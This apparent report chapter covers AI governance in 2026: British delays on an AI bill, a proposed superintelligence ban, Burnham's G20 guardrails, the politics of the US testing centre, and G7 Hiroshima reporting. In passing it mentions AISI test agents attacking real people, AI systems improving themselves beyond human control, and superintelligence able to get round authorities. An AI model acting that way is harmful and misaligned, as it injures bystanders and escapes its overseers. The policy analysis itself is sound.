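Sunak's government did not promise an AI law. At Bletchley in 2023, Sunak argued that Britain should fully understand the most advanced AI before regulating it, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. This was reasonable at the time, because the science department had employed only one AI researcher that June and would have had to define dangerous models in law before it could test one. But the same argument can justify waiting at any time, because nobody ever fully understands a technology that changes every few months.

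Labour promised something narrower than a general AI law. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said the government described its target as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected a bill so narrow that it would do little about existing systems such as ChatGPT.

Even a narrow bill could have helped AISI considerably. In February 2025, a few days before he renamed the institute, Peter Kyle told The Times that the government would make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, he was confident that President Trump would not oppose this. That confidence looks misplaced, since the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold models from AISI.

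The government then let the plan stall. The witness had heard that ministers had put off the consultation until the new year. In October 2025 a peer asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Baroness Lloyd replied for the government two weeks later that Britain already regulated AI through existing rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*. When a new session of Parliament began in May 2026, there was still no bill. In June Lord Holmes urged the government to end its "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). The next King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, is unlikely before late 2027, according to a commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms.

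Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the delay at Labour's conference in autumn 2026, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban.

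Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would apply only to models built in Britain. AISI mostly tests models that American companies train in the United States and sell to British users, and a British rule about training data would not make those models safer.

### Two committees ask for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill in September 2026. It complained mainly that British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one they consider too dangerous, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

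The committee wants stricter obligations for riskier AI systems. It would prohibit a few uses, possibly including subliminal techniques and some uses of biometric data, and would require prior approval for other high-risk systems. A single statutory body would write codes of practice and punish breaches. Many of the committee's concerns have little to do with frontier models. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes evidence that people often do not know when AI has contributed to a decision about them, which makes the decision hard to challenge.

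In its reply on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That is a weak answer to the committee's point about releases, because those regulators cannot act until a system is on the market.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on the most powerful systems. In *Guardrails for Growth*, published in November, it asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law reports that the companies use different thresholds for "unsafe" and that each judges its own models. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from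 raising concerns.

The committee thinks safeguards would help the economy, because small firms would adopt AI with more confidence. It used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This figure does not measure how much of the gain depends on regulation.

The committee's main institutional proposal is a new regulator, separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

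There are good reasons to keep the regulator separate from AISI. Developers share unreleased models with AISI voluntarily, and they would probably be less open with a body that could ban their products. A regulator of dangerous testing would also need to oversee AISI itself, whose test agents attacked real people and organisations in July. The drawback is that a new regulator would compete with AISI for the same few specialists, and would have to rely heavily on AISI's advice until it had hired them.

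Both committees want a statutory regulator with powers over AI systems before their release, but they disagree about what it should cover. The human rights committee would have it cover everything from biometric profiling to frontier models. A bill limited to frontier models would be quicker to write, while a broader one would help more of the people AI already affects. Parliament could pass them separately, and disagreement about scope is a poor reason to pass neither.

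### A bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, has also proposed a much stricter law. On 8 September 2026 he introduced a private member's bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose stated purpose is to prevent such systems from being developed within the United Kingdom.

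The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the authorities. That definition alone would be hard to enforce, since developers may not know that a system meets it until they have built it. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into such a system, as Mondaq (2026) explains in a commentary on the draft.

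More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement through the G20. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government refused to support the bill. It was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but without the government's support the bill had little chance of becoming law and was mainly useful for putting pressure on ministers. Sobel argued that it would force them to reckon with the threat. He also argued that AI safety had to be part of Britain's G20 presidency, and Burnham agreed with him on that point.

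### What Burnham proposed on 30 November

Burnham set out his plans to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He relied on a letter from AISI about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The institute told him this "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. It also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

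The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter on the afternoon of his hearing, which made it politically useful to him. The institute also has some interest in raising public alarm, because its budget has grown as alarm has grown. But its claim about safety techniques is fairly modest, since it concerns missing evidence, which a testing body is well placed to notice.

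The letter also weakens Sunak's case for delaying regulation. He wanted to understand AI first, and he founded AISI partly to do so. Three years later, AISI has advised that signs of self-improvement may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If that is right, a government that waits for clear evidence could act too late.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street published the same day. Each corresponds to gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had found in Britain's own safeguards. The table sorts all ten gaps by guardrail.

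| Burnham's guardrail | What Britain lacks, according to the committee |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Definitions of unacceptable harm; controls on training, testing and containment; powers to halt unsafe development or release; safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses; sufficient protection for whistleblowers |
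| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Legal powers to access models; independent verification of safety claims; mandatory safety assessments before release |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Adequate rules on liability and redress |

Burnham wants leaders to adopt these principles as the Manchester Compact when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK reports that AISI will publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The standards should help, because "independent experts can check" could mean anything from a week with a chatbot to full access to an unreleased model, and governments could sign the principle without agreeing on the test.

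He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to developers who want independent evaluations. This is probably the most useful thing Britain can offer, since few governments could build a comparable team quickly. Sharing it would also take up the time of the staff who test new models for Britain. The latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much of that would pay for work abroad.

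At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He had already given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. These changes bring AI closer to the centre of government, but neither is required by law, so a prime minister with other priorities could undo them without Parliament's approval.

### Should international principles come first?

When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should first agree common principles. The best argument for agreeing principles first is that other countries build nearly all the frontier models. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC (*PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*) that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted a treaty for much the same reason.

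The government used similar reasoning against a proposed "kill switch". Members of the House of Lords wanted ministers to have a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened essential services. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking access at home would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the same systems. This is a sound point about attacks from abroad, but it is less convincing about data centres in Britain, which ministers could presumably order to be shut down.

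The argument about foreign models is strong against a British ban on building superintelligence, since a ban in one country would leave the leading developers free to carry on. It is much weaker against a law requiring companies to report incidents, or to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain, because governments routinely set conditions for foreign products in their own markets. Developers or Washington could still respond to such a law by keeping a model out of Britain, but that risk does not mean Britain has to wait for a global agreement.

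Some of the companies now ask for binding rules. OpenAI has argued for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed principles for AI legislation in November. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small rivals, so their support is partly self-interested. Still, it makes a moderate British law less likely to drive them away.

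A common international standard could spare companies from meeting different rules in each country, and Britain could then write it into national law. But the government could draft a bill during the negotiations and leave the technical details until later. A published draft would also show other governments what Britain meant by its four principles.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insisted that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. There is also a diplomatic reason not to delay. Britain brokered a declaration at Bletchley without having an AI law, but it asked countries only to recognise a danger and work together on it. In Manchester it will ask them to support incident reporting and outside checks, neither of which it requires of developers at home. The European Union and South Korea, both members of the G20, have already passed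 binding laws and could fairly ask why Britain has not. Britain can still offer expertise and a venue, but it has no working law for others to copy and no rules of its own to align with theirs.

The timetable is also slow by the government's own account. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit to act. If ministers wait for the Manchester Compact and then put a bill in the next King's Speech, Parliament is unlikely to pass it before 2028. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling at the rate ITPro reported from AISI's research, it will have grown more than fivefold by the time the leaders meet in Manchester.

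The government could introduce some of the missing duties without waiting for a dedicated AI law by using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament. The bill will tighten rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The reporting duty mainly concerns organisations that suffer an attack, so it would do little to make a developer disclose that its model had carried one out. Business Quarter notes that the bill includes mechanisms for adding requirements, though Burnham accepted that it does not fully deal with AI.

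### Trump's rejection of global rules

Burnham first presented his plan to other leaders at the United Nations in September 2026, offering Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". Hours earlier, Trump had told the same gathering that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Trump also posted that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

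Burnham's case for Britain is that it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the European Union, and works with China, India and Brazil, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Relationships like these helped at Bletchley, where the United States and China both accepted that frontier AI could be dangerous. But a broker is most useful to governments that want a deal and cannot agree on the terms. Trump says he does not want a deal, and he will still be president when the leaders meet in Manchester.

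Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar disagree with him, and in September they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until the government had set up testing and oversight. But Britain has to negotiate with the administration, and a compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies could still make voluntary promises, as they did in Seoul. Those promises would be hard to rely on if the White House asked the companies to do something else.

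The summit series suggests that Britain might get an American signature by leaving safety out of the text. The United States refused to sign in Paris, where the text still briefly covered safety, but signed in New Delhi, where it no longer did. Two cases prove little, particularly as Britain thought the Paris text too weak. Still, Burnham may have to choose between a compact that sets clear duties and one that Trump will accept.

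The G20's record suggests that it is more likely to agree on vague principles than on duties. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes a study of 71 of the group's documents from 2016 to 2024, which found no language of race or rivalry about AI, even during a pandemic and a war. In 2019, under Japan's presidency and during Trump's first term, the group adopted AI principles based on the OECD's and called them "non-binding". The G20 can probably agree on something in Manchester, but getting governments to accept outside checks on their leading companies would be a much bigger step.

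### What came of Modi's compact

Narendra Modi asked the G20 for something very similar a year before Burnham did. On the last day of the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, he called for a global compact on AI that would include effective human oversight, safety by design, transparency and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also said that AI systems that affect human life, security or public trust should be auditable, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

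Modi had a good opportunity to pursue the idea three months later, when India hosted the next AI summit, which he had invited every G20 country to join. The New Delhi declaration left out safety and relied on voluntary measures, so it was not the kind of compact Modi had described. The G20 still had no such compact when Burnham made his own proposal.

Britain has some advantages that India did not. It will chair the G20 for the whole year in which it wants a deal, whereas Modi spoke as another country's presidency was ending. AISI can also draft detailed standards, while India had announced its own safety institute only ten months before Modi's speech. But these advantages will not remove the pressure to soften the text, because a host wants its summit to succeed and a long list of signatures is the easiest success to announce.

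The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked ministers to publish their G20 negotiating priorities within three months, with milestones and the names of the ministers responsible. It wants those priorities to include model access, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases. Unless the government publishes such a list, others will have no stated British aims to compare with the final compact, and ministers could call almost any agreed text a success.

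## The American testing centre under two administrations

Burnham wants independent experts to check how AI developers manage risk. The American government is best placed to do that, because most of the leading developers are under its jurisdiction. It already has a testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The centre has had three names, and three people have run it since April 2026. It still tests frontier models, but it no longer publishes its assessments, and it is much smaller than AISI.

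### From safety to standards to "super intelligence"

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, its job was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including testing advanced models. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium through which companies, universities and other organisations could advise on how to measure AI safety. It started with about 200 partners and grew to about 280.

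Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had held innovators back "under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. But he said the department would go on evaluating American and foreign AI systems and looking for weaknesses in them. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, the centre's new tasks were to write guidelines on AI security, help industry with voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and be the companies' main point of contact in the government.

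The official purpose therefore moved from safety towards security and the needs of industry, while the testing continued. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said in January 2026 that the centre had had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. He wants to write the centre into law, so he has a reason to stress continuity, but the staffing partly supports his claim. In mid-2026 the centre still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

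The change was clearest in what the centre published. Its best-known reports as CAISI were about Chinese models. It compared DeepSeek with leading American models in late 2025, and later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the centre revealed little about its methods.

NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, but the new working groups cover risks, chemical and biological security, and bias in generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium's work before and after the change is hard to compare because NIST has never published records of the consortium's meetings or results.

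The centre's latest name came from "super intelligence", the term Trump began using for AI in September 2026. By the end of that month NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*, and by mid-October the centre was called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's main contact for testing and research, with "SI" where the earlier text had "AI".

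| Name | Mandate | Staff | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models | Around a dozen in 2024 | Joint test with Britain and Singapore |
| CAISI, from June 2025 | AI security, voluntary standards and contact with industry; testing continues | Under a third of AISI's number by July 2026 | Assessments of Chinese models, until the halt in June 2026 |
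| CAISSI, from autumn 2026 | Almost the same wording | No permanent director | Assessments still halted |

The halt to publication is a bigger change than either renaming, and it happened while the centre was still called CAISI.

### Three heads and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of the centre. The White House removed him four days later. According to a Washington Post account summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration.

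If that was the reason, it sets an awkward precedent. Most people who have worked on frontier models gained that experience at one of a few companies, so a centre that has to avoid a disfavoured company's former staff will have fewer good candidates.

Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and came to the Commerce Department from MITRE, a research organisation that works for the government. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* described access of a kind that AISI also depends on:

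- The centre could evaluate models before the public could use them, and again after release.
- Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model was capable of.
- Specialists from other agencies could take part, and some testing could take place in classified settings.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but the two totals are not directly comparable because the centre counted evaluations and may have evaluated some models several times.

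Later that month the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The removal did not in itself cancel the agreements. The centre was still testing frontier models in July, two people familiar with it told Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

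In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked for early government access to new models. Arranging that access was already the centre's job, and some officials complained that the order gave the work to a new group. The following week, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. A national security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre.

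There is a reasonable case for keeping some test results secret, because a detailed account of how a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker. But AISI still publishes a lot, and secrecy is harder to justify for assessments of open models, which anyone can download and test. The halt was also meant to be temporary, but in November, five months later, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* found that the centre was still not publishing. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped.

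The centre had little influence over the biggest AI decision of the summer, the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its staff seem to have tested the restricted model days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser.

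Transformer also compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released alongside their new models. These list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported some privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its testing. But outsiders have more reason to trust AISI's work, because they can see some of its results.

In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department took part, but the centre did not. Fall resigned the same month, after three months in the job. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while looking for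 a permanent one. He was still doing both jobs in November.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The budget was already this small under Biden, and Trump's officials have neither cut it nor persuaded Congress to raise it. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. Spread over two years, the loan brings the centre's resources for 2026 to about $15 million. This helps in the short term but does not replace a larger annual budget.

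Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted them to join the government for limited "tours of duty". His support for testing seems to have grown since January, when he wanted the centre to focus on standards.

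On 18 June 2026, Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), a bill to establish the centre in law. It had a Democratic co-sponsor from the start, and the House science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. In committee he proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The $20 million reflects procedure more than any estimate of the work, because a House rule barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the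 appropriations committee.

The House Science Committee still gave the centre more to do. It recorded amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Each seems sensible for the government to study, but together they would use up part of the new money before the centre could expand its existing work.

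### What the bill would change, and where it stands

No act of Congress authorises the centre, so a commerce secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. H.R. 9363 would make closing it much harder. The bill would also give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth could conflict with a tester's duty to find faults.

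According to PRIA, a service that analyses American bills, the section establishing the centre would expire five years after the bill became law. Even while in force, it would not necessarily protect the centre's independence. The White House removed a director and stopped the centre's reports in 2026 without abolishing the centre. To prevent that, Congress would probably have to write rules on appointments and publication into the law.

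H.R. 9363 has not become law. It is one of 11 bills that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. None of the bills the science committee approved had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the package, which includes $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

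The wider package is much more divisive than the centre. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and most Democrats thought an early version of that provision too broad. Democrats won both houses in November, so they have little reason to accept a compromise in December that they could improve in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting the package's main safety bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

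If H.R. 9363 does not pass before the new Congress begins, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. It would still have a fair chance of passing. The committee vote was unanimous, Kratsios supports putting the centre into law, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) also has provisions on the centre. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. But any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

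### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a summary carried by CNA. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The administration has not published the terms of any transfer, so it is unclear how far the arrangement has gone.

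White House influence over the centre began well before the autumn. A Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it. That would have been around April, the month the White House removed Burns.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons, or soften them to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan technical experts who serve the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security issue. He thinks this puts decisions under executive secrecy and pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

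Others think the move could make the centre more prominent and better funded. The summer's events lend this view some support, because the centre tested an important model while people closer to the president decided what to do about it. The centre's independence matters less if nobody with power reads its results. Kratsios had also spoken in favour of a larger budget, and a White House that relied on the centre's work would have more reason to ask Congress for one.

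AISI kept publishing after Burnham moved it into his own office, so a testing body can be close to a head of government and still publish. The worry in the American case is that staff would report to Cairncross, who was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders have very little to check without publications.

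The benefits look uncertain too. Cairncross lost his job in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, will succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The centre may have lost any influence it had gained through him. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The other leaders named in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* come from the trade regulator, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, not from the centre or the Commerce Department.

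Trump's voluntary accord with the AI companies could reduce the centre's role further. The companies promised to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended. Outside auditors could add a check, but the companies can limit the auditors' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would have if the largest companies relied on their own evaluations and on evaluators they had hired. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

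### A smaller institute in the country with the companies

AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count, which includes half of the technology loan. Associated Press reported a funding gap of about eight to one, which leaves out the loan. At $20 million a year, the centre would still have less than a quarter of AISI's current £66 million. At $100 million, it would have slightly more than AISI, at least until AISI receives the extra £120 million it was promised in October.

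| Test | American centre | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | $10 million a year since 2024, plus a loan | £66 million a year, with more promised |
| Access | Ties with at least five leading developers; still testing in July 2026 | Tests many leading models before release, but missed Mythos 5.1 |
| Legal footing | None; a bill has passed committee | None; the government has not introduced a bill |
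| Public output | Model assessments halted since June 2026 | Publishes often, but holds back sensitive results |
| Following abroad | Supplied the draft behind the network's first guidance; missed its latest joint test | Coordinates the network; helped to lead all three joint tests |

The centre's access to models probably grew under Trump, since the May agreements brought in more developers. Its funding has stayed flat while the models have multiplied and become much more capable, so it has fallen relative to the centre's task. The centre also publishes less than it used to.

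The American government has power over the companies even though its centre is small. Officials can put pressure on the companies without offering expertise in return, as they did when they asked the companies to hold models back from Britain, so they may have felt less need for a large institute.

That saving is risky because officials who can block a model still need to know whether it is dangerous enough to block. A stronger centre could help them decide, if they listened to it.

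The halt also limits what other countries can learn from American tests. Governments can adopt NIST's guidelines, but while AISI has tested models jointly with the centre, most governments don't and depend on what it publishes. Help with AI agents would be especially useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Testers have to examine every step an agent takes, because an agent that booked the right flight may have made a serious mistake along the way.

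## Japan and the G7's Hiroshima process

Japan sought leadership by writing rules, because it has neither the US government's power over the AI companies nor a testing team like Britain's. In May 2023, half a year before the Bletchley summit, it used its position as chair of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to start the Hiroshima AI Process. The chair rotates every year, and three governments have held it since, which is long enough to see what became of Japan's initiative.

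### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

In December 2023, G7 leaders approved the results of the Hiroshima process, which included guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 actions cover areas such as risk assessment, information security, transparency, the labelling of AI-generated content and safety research. The code was voluntary, and at first nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed it.

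Italy took over the chair in 2024 and dealt with that gap. At the G7's request, it urged the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries with a permanent staff, to find a way to monitor the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD turned the 11 actions into a questionnaire, tested it in mid-2024 and launched it in February 2025. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had committed to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full and invites it to update them every year.

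Japan kept promoting the process after its year as G7 president ended. In May 2024 it set up a Friends Group for governments that support the process. The group had grown to 56 countries and regions by April 2026, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening Japan's safety institute. That is wide support for a G7 text, though the code's demands fall on developers and governments that endorse it have to do little.

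### Two rounds of reports

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025, 19 of them by the end of April. It published another 35 between October and 19 November 2026. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations reported again.

| Country of the organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
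| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Nearly all the growth came from France, which held the G7 chair in 2026. No British, Italian or Chinese organisation reported in either year. Meta and xAI did not report either.

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. It is simpler for small firms, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. The OECD (2026) announced at the time that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, but only about 20 of them had reported by 19 November. Those that had not included Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral.

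The wider membership makes the number of reporting organisations less informative about frontier AI. The 35 that reported in 2026 include Paris's public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea. Such organisations may well benefit from thinking through how they use AI, but the G7 wrote the code for developers of advanced systems, and only a few of the 35 build anything near the frontier.

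The OECD studied the first reports in September 2025. It found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate them, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD now says the study covered 25 reports, but five of those came out after the study, so it probably covered 20.

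I would not put much weight on the favourable findings. The OECD does not check what organisations submit, and it warns that a listing does not certify that they comply with the code. Its study therefore could not show whether companies described their practices accurately. A developer can also answer every question without saying which risks would stop it from releasing a model, something the Seoul commitments required. The reports are still useful for comparing companies, and outsiders can point to a company's published answers if it later behaves differently.

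### What later G7 hosts did with AI safety

Canada chaired the G7 in 2025 and gave AI a different emphasis. At Kananaskis, Alberta, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity". The main initiatives were a competition to speed up government use of AI and a roadmap to help small companies adopt it. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that the governance of frontier models was mostly absent. They thought the G7 could easily have agreed on joint research into evaluations, or on procedures for companies to disclose dangers.

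Their criticism is fair when applied to the G7 leaders. But the OECD was collecting and publishing the first Hiroshima reports that same spring, and it could continue without a new decision from the leaders.

The G7 said more about severe risks under France's presidency. In the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* of 29 May 2026, ministers recognised that malicious actors could misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They praised the revised Hiroshima framework and planned to discuss with members of the network of institutes how to make risk assessments easier to compare. The declaration does not mention loss of control. It calls for "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, whereas the Hiroshima process had called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

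Even so, the text is much stronger than the New Delhi declaration from three months earlier. The United States belongs to the G7, so the Trump administration will apparently accept a text that names weapons risks, at least among a small group of allies and when the risks are presented as a security issue.

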